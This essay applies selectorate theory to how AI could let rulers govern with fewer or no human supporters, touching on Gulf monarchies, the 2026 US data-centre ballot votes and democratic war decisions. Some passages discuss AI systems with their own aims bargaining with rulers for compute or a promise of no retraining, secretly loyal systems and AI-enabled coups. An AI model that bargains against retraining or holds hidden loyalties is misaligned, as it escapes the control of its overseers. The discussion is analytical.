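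Good institutions can limit a ruler even in an autocracy. Zakharov (2018), in *Resource curse in autocracies*, models a dictator who divides the country's resources between economic development and his own security. If security rises in proportion to what he spends on it, a windfall can lead him to spend less on development than before. If courts, a legislature or term limits make each further gain in security require more spending than the last, he spends at least some of the windfall on development. Zakharov's example is Mexico, where a one-party regime limited each president to a single six-year term and later democratised despite an oil boom.

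A country may find it much harder to build such institutions if it waits until AI income arrives. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* argues that the unaccountable institutions behind the resource curse also prevent the reforms that would cure it. A ruler who already lives off AI income would have little reason to let a parliament or independent auditors control how she spends it.

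## What would a ruler do who needed no human supporters?

A ruler who relies on machines still has to keep the loyalty of anyone who could hand those machines to a rival. Suppose AI keeps reducing the number of such people until none are left. The table extends the worked example down to zero such people, with a budget of $1 billion a year.

| Coalition size (W) | Ruler keeps | Public goods | Each supporter's pay |
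|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $732 million | $6.5 million | $2.6 million |
| 10 | $748 million | $630,000 | $25 million |
| 1 | $750 million | $63,000 | $250 million |
| 0 | $1 billion | None required | – |

Replacing 99 of the ruler's last 100 supporters gains her only $18 million a year, but replacing the last one gains her another $250 million a year. Her share rises slowly towards 75% as W shrinks, then jumps to 100% when W reaches zero.

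### The price of the last supporter

A rival can offer the only remaining supporter almost the whole $1 billion, but only for one year, because once in power he will almost certainly choose somebody else. The ruler offers less money but pays it every year. With square-root utilities and δ (the weight people give to next year) at 0.5, a secure yearly income is worth as much as a single payment four times as large. The ruler must therefore pay at least $250 million a year to match the rival's offer, which is about the total her 100 supporters used to share.

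The size of the jump depends on how much supporters value extra money. The survival condition that Zeilberger sets out works for many utility functions, and with a single supporter public goods hardly matter. If x is the supporter's yearly pay and B is the budget, the condition reduces to

u(x) ≥ (1 − δ) × u(B)

The next table shows the least the ruler can pay for different versions of u, again with δ at 0.5.

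| Value of x dollars to the supporter | Yearly pay | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|
| x | $500 million | 50% |
| √x | $250 million | 75% |
| Fourth root of x | $62.5 million | 94% |
| ln(1 + x) | $32,000 | 99.997% |

The supporter's cost also depends on patience. With square-root utility and δ at 0.9, it is $10 million. A supporter who soon has all the money he wants might cost no more than a clerk. We can therefore conclude little about any real ruler from the 75% figure.

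If only one supporter can operate the machines, he might demand everything the ruler has. Any rival would keep him, like the engineers, so he would risk nothing by defecting.

### Why one differs from none

Selectorate theory predicts policy from what leaders must do to stay in power. A ruler who needs even one supporter must give him enough to keep his support, or she loses power. If she needs no supporters, none of her decisions can remove her from office, so the theory can't predict her policies. Building hospitals and closing them would both be consistent with it. To guess which she will do, we would need to know what she wants.

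Zeilberger, following the 2003 book, defines the winning coalition to include at least the leader, so W can't fall below one. But if the leader is the only member, no rival can win her over, so the result is the same.

In the example, the public loses only $63,000 of public goods when the last supporter goes. But the model assumes that supporters care only about the goods they receive. A real person might refuse to order a massacre or to bomb a city where his sister lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that the possibility of a coup or uprising has checked the worst abuses. One essential person with a conscience could still provide some of that check, though the last supporter could also be as cruel as the ruler.

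### Could a machine be a supporter?

Gunitsky retells a fable by Stanisław Lem about King Murdas, who has his ministers, court and family killed because he fears them. He then has himself extended mechanically into every corner of his capital, until he and his kingdom are one machine and nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to plot against him.

Most machines could not choose to abandon a ruler for a rival. A drone obeys whoever holds the access codes, so neither the ruler nor the rival needs to win it over. If someone else holds the codes, that person may belong to the ruler's coalition. If a system is secretly loyal to its designer, the designer may belong to the coalition too, and the danger to the ruler comes from the designer.

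An AI system that had its own aims and could choose whom to obey would be different, because the ruler would fall if the system sided with a rival. People are coalition members for the same reason. Formally, a member must also belong to the selectorate, which consists of human residents, but the mathematics does not depend on that restriction.

The ruler would then have to work out what would secure the system's support. If that was computing power, or a promise that nobody would retrain the system, she could offer it as a private good. But if a rival needed the same system to govern, the loyalty norm would give her little help, and she might have to spend almost her whole budget on keeping the system's support.

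A system that cared only about public goods would instead force the ruler to spend her whole budget on the public to stay in power. Future public goods cancel out of the survival condition, so the system compares only what each candidate offers this year, and the rival offers to spend the whole budget. In the model, one such system would do more for ordinary people than 500,000 voters would, but only if a rival were available and the system's idea of the public good resembled that of ordinary people. A system that could choose between human rulers might also not need a human ruler.

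If a million copies of an AI system always reached the same decision, they would amount to one supporter rather than a large coalition, and the ruler could not play them off against one another. Copies that had learned different things, or worked for different ministries, might disagree often enough for her to do so.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Laws work by threatening people with punishment, and AI agents that punishment doesn't deter could break the law or act against the regime, even from abroad. Automation would also leave more citizens unemployed and aggrieved. A ruler has good reason to worry about AI agents she doesn't control, but she could use her own systems to hunt them. Her rule is in more danger if she can't tell which systems are hers.

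### Staying at zero

If the machines have no goals of their own and obey only the ruler, a stroke could leave them without a commander. She could authorise someone to take over while she is ill, but that person, or the doctor who certifies the illness, could then seize power by declaring her unfit. An heir creates a similar danger, because he gains if she dies early. She could keep the heir's name secret, even from the heir, and have the machines announce it after her death.

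The ruler could also do without an heir. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dead dictator's values indefinitely. But no instructions could cover every situation, so the AI would have to judge what she would have wanted in those she never imagined. Its interpretation would govern people's lives, and nobody could correct it.

While she is alive, the hardest people to do without are those who can alter her AI systems. Gunitsky describes how engineers could help bring down a ruler without attacking her, by striking a deal with a rival and letting warnings arrive a few hours late, much as the Praetorian Guard got rid of Nero by abandoning him. If AI replaced the engineers, she would have to be sure that the new systems were not secretly loyal to someone else. 80,000 Hours warns that such systems could pass their loyalty on to the systems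 they help to build.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, says a new ruler could replace even the people who helped with the coup, which would make her hold on power unusually stable. That is true only if she can check the AI systems that replace them, and a ruler who can't read the code has to trust a person or another machine to do it for her.

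Foreign governments could remove her too, although they don't belong to her selectorate. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that countries leading in AI could cut others off from it, which would have much the same effect as a national strike. Only a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies. But foreign pressure would not necessarily help her people, since she could respond by buying more weapons instead of opening clinics.

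A ruler who needed no supporters might still face a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that decides how much wealth to share. The elite shares just enough to make revolt not worth the risk, so people benefit from the threat of a revolution that never happens. The paper concedes that such a model can't explain the revolutions that do happen, and it treats Russia up to 1917 as a case where an autocrat refused to give way. If machines could defeat any crowd, the elite would not need to share anything to prevent a revolt.

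Past automation provoked revolts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. It concludes that a smooth transition to rule by technology is unlikely. That seems right, but the British government put down both movements, so they are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will succeed.

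AI could help rebels as well as rulers. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that activists can use it to organise and expose corruption, which has become much harder to hide. 80,000 Hours implies that this might not matter, because if machines do all the work and fighting, people have no labour to withhold and no force to match the ruler's. Better organisation would then bring larger crowds onto the streets, but they would be no harder to disperse.

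A ruler could probably do without human supporters for months or even years, but doing so for a lifetime looks much harder. Even people who take extreme concentration of power seriously often have a small group in mind rather than one person. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), for instance, estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future. Even a group that small can split, and its members can remove one another.

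### Would abundance make such rule tolerable?

In the worked example, a ruler with 100 supporters spends $6.5 million on public goods, while a ruler with 500,000 supporters spends $993 million. The first ruler would need a budget about 150 times larger to match the second. Reaching it would take about 103 years if her budget grew by 5% a year, or about 19 years if it grew by 30%.

A ruler with only one supporter would need a budget about 16,000 times larger. If she had no supporters, no budget would be large enough to guarantee that she provided any public goods. She might still provide those that brought in more tax than they cost, but machines could remove that incentive too. Any other public goods would depend on her generosity.

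Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks a little generosity would be enough to support people. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people as well off as they are now, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and many people who are getting rich from AI say they want to give money away. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst outcome under an oligarchy would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

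The 25% is poor evidence for what an unconstrained ruler would do, because American politicians who stopped paying pensions would lose the next election. The 2% is more relevant, though much of that money doesn't go to poor people. Alexander also accepts that many people could suffer before growth arrives and that oligarchy would threaten democracy and freedom. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he writes that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for countries to serve their citizens, so there may be less redistribution in the future than there is now, though he claims it could still be enough.

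Whether it is enough depends on what else the ruler wants. Suppose she spends x on her own projects and y on the public, and cares about the public a tenth as much. If she has diminishing returns from both, she might maximise

√x + 0.1√y

Her best choice is to set y at 1% of x, which is about what Alexander needs after hundredfold growth. If she cared a hundredth as much, she would give 0.01%, enough after ten-thousandfold growth. Under these assumptions, a ruler with any concern for other people eventually gives them enough to live comfortably.

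Now suppose that her appetite for her own projects never fades, because she wants to build as many computers or settle as many planets as possible. She might then maximise

x + m√y

where m measures how much she cares about the public. She spends m²/4 on other people and everything else on her projects. That amount stays the same even if her budget grows a millionfold, so growth makes nobody else better off. Alexander's argument therefore needs a ruler who is slightly kind and whose other ambitions have limits. Nobody knows how common such people are among those who would seize power or be handed it.

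80,000 Hours gives some reasons for hope but doesn't find them very convincing. A ruler who was certain of staying in power would have no practical need to torture dissidents or censor the press, and might be competent and want to improve the world. But it argues that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that even a well-meaning ruler could impose mistaken values that nobody could later challenge. It cites the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power that killed about a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. They did so with thousands of human helpers, which shows that needing helpers can be a weak check on rulers.

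Carvalho doubts that elites would pay for a basic income once they no longer needed people's work. A feudal lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others, and tradition bound him to them. A family that owned a robot factory could have its robots grow its food, build its houses and teach its children. It would need no employees and, since it bought and sold nothing, would pay little tax. Carvalho expects shared identity and sympathy to fade as the rich withdraw from everyone else. He presents this as a worst case, and he underrates how long habits and loyalties can last. But he does identify a problem with relying on generosity, since people tend to be most generous to those they know.

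Laine makes a similar case in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. *The window for political revolution is closing soon* asks why a state would keep paying a basic income to people who can neither work for it nor overthrow it. A promise of income for life would be no more credible than the ruler's promise of a pension to a minister she no longer needs.

Savings might not protect people either. Alexander calculates that $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. *On owning galaxies* argues that property rights would probably not survive such a transition. Under a ruler who needed no supporters, those rights would survive only if she chose to respect them, because no court could force her to.

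Guaranteed wealth would not give people political freedom. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to treating a permanent underclass as tolerable because it would be rich by 2026 standards. A free press is dangerous to a ruler rather than expensive, so a larger budget gives her no reason to allow one. A completely secure ruler could safely allow a free press, but she would also lose nothing by banning it once the economy no longer depended on informed people, so even slight doubt about her safety would be reason enough to keep the ban.

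### Citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are the closest existing example of rulers who have enormous wealth and little need for most residents' support. They treat their citizens very differently from how they treat the migrants who do most of the work.

In January 2011, within days of the Tunisian president's fall, Kuwait's emir promised every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. The official occasion was a pair of national anniversaries. About 1.1 million citizens qualified, but some 2.4 million foreign residents did not. Kuwait could have afforded the roughly $8 billion needed to pay them the same grant, since its sovereign wealth fund held hundreds of billions.

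Qatar, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, raised the basic pay and benefits of citizens in civilian state jobs by 60% later that year. It introduced a minimum wage for all workers only in 2021, at 1,000 riyals a month plus food and housing. That is about $3,300 a year, in a country that produced more than $60,000 per resident.

Supporters of the abundance argument can point to the citizens, who live far better than their political power alone would seem to require. But rulers had reasons to be generous to them. Citizens could join a revolt, they staffed the army and the ministries, and Kuwaitis also had an elected parliament at the time. Migrants had no such leverage, and employers could send them home. Many still earned more than they could in their own countries, but great wealth raised their pay only to roughly what it took to attract them.

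Wealth did not bring citizens political freedom either. Political parties are banned or have no legal status in all six Gulf monarchies, including those where citizens pay no income tax and get free health care.

People whom AI had replaced could be in a weaker position than either the Gulf's citizens or its migrant workers. A ruler who needed no supporters and feared no revolt would lack the Gulf rulers' political reasons for looking after citizens, and with machines doing the work, she would have no reason to pay migrants. She might still feel some loyalty to her own people, as Gulf rulers may do. We can't tell from the Gulf how well that loyalty would protect people, because citizens there have never had to rely on it alone.

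## Can AI shrink the coalition inside a democracy?

Voters in a democracy can remove their government, which most citizens of the Gulf monarchies cannot do. Election rules determine how many votes a leader needs, which is a strong objection to the idea that AI could shrink a democracy's winning coalition (W). In the earlier example of a country with 100 districts of 1,000 voters, a party needs 25,551 votes to govern, and it would need the same number if AI did every job. Automation leaves W unchanged as long as officials count the votes and the loser has to leave office.

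But that condition depends on people. If a president could lose an election and stay in office with the help of 100 people, W would be 100, whatever the constitution required. It helps to separate formal W, the number of votes a leader needs under the election rules, from effective W, the number of supporters she needs in practice. The two stay equal only while enough people refuse to help a leader who breaks the rules.

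On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted against martial law within hours, and Yoon gave way. The commander of the special forces later said he had been ordered to drag the lawmakers out and had not done so. If the troops had been machines that obeyed only the president, they might have cleared the chamber.

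Suppose a president has just lost an election and can stay only if ten officials and commanders all cooperate, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If she succeeds, she will need only 100 supporters and will keep $732 million a year, as in the worked example. If she fails, the punishment is as bad for her as losing $100 million a year. She gains by trying only if her chance of success is above 12%. Her chance is 11% with ten people involved, but it would be 33% if obedient software took over five of the ten jobs.

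She could do even better without AI by filling all ten posts with people who were 95% likely to cooperate, which would make her chance 60%. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, but one official's public refusal can embolden the others. Even so, automating a handful of posts could put an election at risk without changing the voting rules.

### Officials who refuse

Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants are a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI is making officials easier to monitor by combining records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa supports the argument with cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes.

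There are signs of this in the United States. Northeastern University's *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* cites reports that DOGE, the government efficiency team led by Elon Musk, scanned federal employees' messages for hostility towards Musk or President Trump.

Nagawa's argument is weakest where it moves from watching officials to controlling them. In January 2021, Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to find 11,780 votes. Raffensperger refused during the call, so Trump would have learned nothing new from surveillance. Trump couldn't dismiss him either, because Georgia's voters elect their secretary of state. Whether officials refuse openly depends mainly on whether the leader can remove them, which is a good reason to adopt Nagawa's proposal for stronger legal protection.

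Surveillance is a greater threat to officials who leak documents or quietly delay harmful orders. Software would flag innocent colleagues too, so a leader would struggle if she had to prove each case to a tribunal. But she may not need proof if officials believe the software detects everything. The University of Georgia paper *The “Calibration Dilemma”* describes this as a bluff that works until people learn how to evade the system.

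Officials who can obstruct unlawful orders can also obstruct the lawful policies of a government that voters chose. If AI only made officials carry out those policies faster, it would strengthen voters' control.

Replacing officials would go further than watching them. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) notes that a president's orders often have no real effect until civil servants change what they do. AI agents could remove that step. The Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 federal uses of AI, but most governments have so far talked more about automating tasks than about removing officials who could refuse orders. In Britain, Keir Starmer announced in March 2025 that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, expects fewer public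 jobs to disappear than headlines suggest, because officials also have to settle conflicts between interests and answer for their decisions.

However, the number of government jobs is a poor guide to effective W, because a government could keep 99% of its staff and still automate the few posts whose holders could stop a stolen election.

Automation could also weaken the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that automating decisions now left to officials' discretion could produce either an overbearing state or one that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. In the second case, a leader might still need millions of votes but have less power to give voters what they want.

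### Voters whose work nobody needs

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that elites extended the vote largely because they needed ordinary people. They wanted large armies, taxes to pay for wars and educated workers, and they offered political rights in return. If machines did the fighting and most of the work, elites would get little for sharing power. They would also have more to lose, because voters in a more unequal country would demand more redistribution.

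The evidence comes from a review of existing research. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, and democratisation coincided with a growing demand for skilled workers in Britain and the United States. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. The review also concentrates on changes that rulers led or assisted and largely leaves out revolutions, so it was likely to find that elites acted for their own reasons. It gives little weight to the fear of revolt, partly because countries with more guns are not noticeably more democratic, but this is weak evidence because unarmed crowds have brought down many governments.

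A bigger difficulty is that the reasons elites granted the vote may not determine whether they can take it back. Retired people do little paid work and will never fight in a war, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Once people can vote a government out, it has to satisfy enough of them whether or not it needs their labour.

Von Knebel partly answers this by arguing that democracies have also survived because they outperformed dictatorships in war, economic growth and handling information, and that AI could remove these advantages. But slow growth alone does not abolish elections. Somebody has to cancel or ignore them, and the people whose help they need may refuse. Von Knebel therefore gives a better explanation of why elites might want to end democracy than of how they would do it.

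Income from machines would strengthen that motive. In the earlier revenue model, a leader who relies on wage taxes and cuts her coalition from 5,000 people to 100 sees her revenue fall from about 124,000 to 85,000, of which she keeps about 20,000. If machines earned the 124,000, her revenue would not fall, and she would keep about 79,000. But while elections still bind her, the change in her income makes little difference to what she provides.

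Income has shifted away from wages fairly slowly. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports that US workers' share of national income fell to 58% from about 64%, where it had been for most of the postwar period. If tax rates stayed the same, this would make wage taxes less important, but a government would still be far from able to ignore what its people earn.

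### Can elections absorb the shock?

Carles Boix, who helped develop the model of rulers and their allies discussed earlier, is more hopeful about rich democracies. If AI hurts enough voters, politicians who fear losing the next election have a reason to respond, for instance by paying for retraining or restricting the technology. Boix calls this re-equilibration. Wealth should also help, because the rich mind higher taxes less as they get richer. None of the 69 democracies that collapsed between 1800 and 2007 had an income above $10,000 a head. Boix expects AI to do more damage in poorer countries, which have less money to help people who lose their jobs.

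That record may not hold for a country where AI does most of the work, because all the rich democracies in it needed their workers. The record is also weaker than it was in 2007. Hungary was well above $10,000 a head when the V-Dem project stopped classing it as a democracy in 2020. Viktor Orbán had spent years tilting elections in his favour, but he still needed to win them, and voters have since removed his government. Feldstein and Joshi, in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, give some of the credit to people who exposed corruption and found ways around the state-controlled media.

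Re-equilibration also works only if politicians answer to voters, and Boix warns that the owners of AI could use their money to prevent this. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s, and four times as much by 2012.

AI could increase donors' influence by doing the work of campaign volunteers. A candidate who can buy software to write messages and call voters has less need to keep a thousand door-knockers enthusiastic and more need to please whoever pays for the software. It is hard to tell how far this has gone because, according to an October 2026 post on Schneier on Security, most campaign use of AI probably happens at consultants and other contractors, which do not have to publish detailed accounts of their spending.

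But donors and volunteers matter to a candidate because they help win votes, so neither group replaces the voters in W. The 2026 US midterm elections showed that money can fail to win votes. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that political groups funded by the crypto and AI industries spent $250 million, and that most of the money they put into competitive races backed losers. Many of those losers were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so some would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. The groups also spent money on candidates who were certain to win, and that money may still buy influence with them.

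Political money around AI is also divided. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million from groups focused on AI alone, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry's power. When rich donors disagree, voters still have a choice, though donors may decide which issues candidates talk about.

### Companies that a government cannot do without

A government may also come to depend on a few AI companies. Privacy International warns in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* that public services are adopting AI systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, some from private suppliers. According to the peace network TRANSCEND, the US military used Maven, a network of systems built by contractors led by Palantir, in the 2026 conflict with Iran.

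Like the power-station engineer in the first section, a company can be essential without having any say over who governs. A prime minister who needs its software still needs 12 million votes. She may give the company generous contracts, but voters can turn against her if public services suffer as a result.

An AI company would become much more dangerous if its systems could keep an incumbent in office after she lost an election. It might run the software used to command the army, or the databases that officials need to transfer power. Effective W could then shrink to the company's leaders and a few others. The section on AI companies discusses the separate problem of who controls those leaders.

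### What American voters did in November 2026

The clearest recent evidence that voters still have power over the AI industry comes from votes on data centres, the buildings that house its computers. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict their construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) that the industry lost 40 of them.

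Politicians had started to respond months earlier. In Michigan, William Lawrence did not plan to campaign against data centres but took up the issue because voters kept raising it, and he then won a Democratic primary for Congress (OPB, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, 2026). A Gallup survey found that about 71% of American adults opposed having a data centre built in their area. McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026) names Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, as the most prominent leader to change course. He still lost to an opponent who had called on him to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

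This is much like the process Boix describes. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity.

AI was also a newly prominent issue in the national campaign, and candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). It is less clear how much AI affected the result. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because some voters who cared about AI, such as lifelong Democrats who hate data centres, would have voted the same way anyway.

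Data centres are an unusually easy target for voters. A company needs land, electricity and permits in a particular place, and the people who live there can see and hear what it builds. Voters don't get a local referendum on whether the army should buy autonomous drones or a ministry should replace its lawyers with software. The votes are good evidence that formal W still binds politicians, but weaker evidence that voters could stop the kinds of automation most likely to reduce effective W. Congress may give voters some influence over those kinds of automation. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to examine whether the Department of War's relationships with leading AI developers have affected what it buys.

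### Could AI strengthen voters?

AI could also help voters hold leaders to account. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. In an experiment with around 3,000 people, those who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false. In 2016, activists in Brazil built a program called Rosie to search lawmakers' expense claims for suspicious payments and publish what it found.

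This would make it harder for a leader to win votes without delivering anything, though it would not add anyone to W. The experiment only modestly supports this, since people learned about as much from ordinary internet searches. AI's main advantage may be doing tedious work that few citizens would do themselves, such as reading every expense claim.

Page's hopeful scenario requires AI systems to serve the people who use them, and AI companies to have little central control over what those systems say. If two or three companies supplied most voters with political information, a leader could gain more from winning over those companies than from answering millions of questions honestly. Voters could protect themselves by comparing rival systems, but only if those systems were independent of each other.

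The same technology can also help governments watch their citizens. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about one employee or informant for every 60 people, and Page points out that AI could do much of that work for a fraction of the cost. Feldstein and Joshi report that the worldwide average score for digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores also rose from low levels in the United States, Argentina and Italy.

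### Signs to look for before elections change

The usual measures of W would probably miss an early decline, because they record the rules for elections, parties and succession. The decline would show up earlier in what happens when an official refuses an unlawful order. The refusal still works if it stops the order or a court protects the official. But if software under the leader's direct control carries out the order anyway, effective W may already be smaller than formal W.

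Another sign would be a new government that could not change what the old one had automated. It might win an election but be unable to replace the supplier of its military software, or find that people loyal to its predecessor still held the access codes.

The 40 local votes against data centres provide a more immediate check. State lawmakers could lawfully override some of them, but that would not mean W had shrunk if those lawmakers still faced the same voters. It would be more worrying if companies kept building in defiance of the restrictions and neither courts nor elected officials could stop them.

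Spending on public goods would probably fall only after the coalition had shrunk, because a leader can safely cut it only once she no longer needs most of her voters. By then it may be too late for them to object. A recession or a change of party could produce a similar cut, so spending alone would be an unreliable warning.

A leader's response to unpopularity may be more informative. Abbott changed his policy on data centres when voters turned against them, as a politician who needs their votes would. A leader who plans to stay in office but keeps losing support and makes no effort to win it back might have found another way to stay.

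## Would automated armies change which rulers go to war?

A leader who needs millions of votes can lose them by losing a war. Selectorate theory uses this risk to explain the democratic peace. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, democracies are about as prone to conflict as other countries but almost never fight each other. Automated armies could undermine this explanation because they may change how many soldiers die, what it takes to fight hard and who can punish a ruler for losing.

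### Fighting hard and choosing carefully

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from the fact that defeat hurts everyone in a country, whether or not they support the leader. She can improve her chance of winning by putting more money into the war, but that leaves less for her supporters.

Suppose an extra $100 million would raise the chance of victory from 50% to 70%, and defeat would be as bad for each resident as losing $5,000. The extra effort is worth 20% of $5,000, or $1,000, to each supporter. In a coalition of 100, each would give up $1 million to pay for it. In a coalition of 10,000, each would give up $10,000, and in a coalition of 500,000 only $200. Supporters want the extra effort if

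W > cost of the effort / (rise in the chance of victory × loss from defeat)

which here means a coalition of more than 100,000 people.

The next step concerns the leader's job. After a defeat, a leader with a small coalition can keep her supporters loyal with private goods. A leader with a large coalition depends on successful policy and has just failed at it. Let n be a leader's chance of staying in office after a negotiated settlement and s her chance after a defeat, and suppose that victory makes her safe. If she cares only about her job, she should fight when her chance of victory is above

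(n − s)/(1 − s)

Suppose n is 90% for every leader, while s is 20% with a large coalition and 85% with a small one. A leader with a large coalition then needs an 88% chance of victory before she will fight, while a leader with a small coalition needs only 33%.

Two leaders with large coalitions can't both have an 88% chance of beating each other, so at least one of them would rather negotiate. Each also knows the other would fight hard, which makes an easy victory less likely. Two leaders with small coalitions may both be willing to fight whenever each has between a 33% and 67% chance of winning.

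None of this protects weak countries from democracies. A prime minister who is 95% sure of winning can risk attacking, and a king she wants to depose has no reason to give in, since he would lose his throne either way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count this in their theory's favour, because colonial conquest is hard to explain with theories that attribute the democratic peace to shared norms. A weak democracy could be just as tempting a target, but its leader would usually make concessions before fighting began.

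### The record of past wars

When the theory's developers tested these predictions on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993, leaders with large coalitions tended to avoid wars unless their odds were overwhelming, while leaders with small coalitions did not. When wars dragged on, democracies increased their effort more than autocracies did. The problems of measuring W from a country's institutions also affect these tests.

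Democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight, according to *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam 2002). That rate is high, since a typical war has a loser for every winner, but democracies might win because they fight better or because they pick easier wars. *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam 1998) tried to separate the two explanations. If democracies fight better, they should also win when attacked. If they choose carefully, their advantage should appear in the wars they start. The study found an advantage in both cases, but a weaker one for democracies that were attacked.

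Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, disputes even this. He counts draws as outcomes and puts countries that join a war late in a separate group, and finds that democracies are then no longer significantly more likely to win. He also points to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the Vietnam War in 1965 although victory was far from certain, partly because he feared the political cost of backing down. The formula can be consistent with Johnson's decision. If a settlement would leave a democratic leader only a 40% chance of keeping her job, she should fight if her chance of victory is above 25%. But democratic caution then depends on voters accepting a compromise, which they may not do.

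The evidence that defeat is worse for democratic leaders is weaker still. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after losing the Gulf War in 1991, as the theory predicts. But Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta, lost his post within days of surrendering the Falklands to Britain in 1982. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argue that the result of a war generally matters less to a democratic leader's tenure than to a dictator's, and that democratic leaders also have less to fear from losing office. If they are right, the example above has its two survival rates reversed, and democratic leaders avoid war because they risk less by compromising.

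In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, Fearon (2013) considers democracies willing to conquer and exploit other countries. Their citizens gain less from conquest than an autocrat would because they share the proceeds with more people, but they also have less to lose, since higher taxes are not as bad as losing power. Which effect matters more depends on attitudes to risk and on the cost of war, and automation could change that cost.

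*Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (2019) examines 68 cases in which weaker states publicly mobilised their forces, hoping that other countries would put pressure on a stronger opponent. It finds no association between the size of the winning coalition and whether war followed. This is only modest evidence against the theory, because the sample is small and leaves out rulers whose supporters stopped them from mobilising.

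### One final offer

The survival formula compares war with a settlement on fixed terms. In real disputes, the terms depend on what each side thinks the other will accept. Arena and Nicoletti argue that once a model includes this bargaining, selectorate theory no longer clearly predicts a democratic peace. If one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, war becomes less likely as that side's coalition grows, but more likely as the other side's does.

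A simpler model than theirs gives the same pattern. Two countries dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War costs the country making the offer a. It doesn't know the other side's cost, which could be anything from 0 to C with equal probability. If it demands 50 + d, the other side refuses whenever its own cost is below d, so the chance of war is d/C. The proposer expects

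(1 − d/C)(50 + d) + (d/C)(50 − a)

This is highest when d = (C − a)/2, which makes the chance of war ½(1 − a/C).

Leaders with large coalitions answer to more of the people who suffer in a war, so suppose that war costs these leaders between 0 and 40, and leaders with small coalitions between 0 and 20. In the table, the proposer's own cost is the average for leaders with its coalition size.

| Coalition making the offer | Coalition receiving it | Demand | Chance of war |
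|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 55 | 25% |
| Large | Small | 50 | 0% |
| Small | Large | 65 | 38% |
| Large | Large | 60 | 25% |

Two democracies are now as likely to fight as two dictatorships. A democracy's reluctance to fight leads it to propose moderate terms, but it also encourages others to demand more from it, and sometimes they demand too much.

The chance of war depends heavily on the bargaining rule. When a dictatorship and a democracy have a dispute, it is 38% if the dictator makes the final offer and zero if the democracy does. If they could exchange several offers, a democracy that received an excessive demand could make a counteroffer instead of fighting. The result also depends on the dictator's uncertainty about how much war would cost the democracy. If he knew the cost was at least 20, he would demand 70 and get it without a fight.

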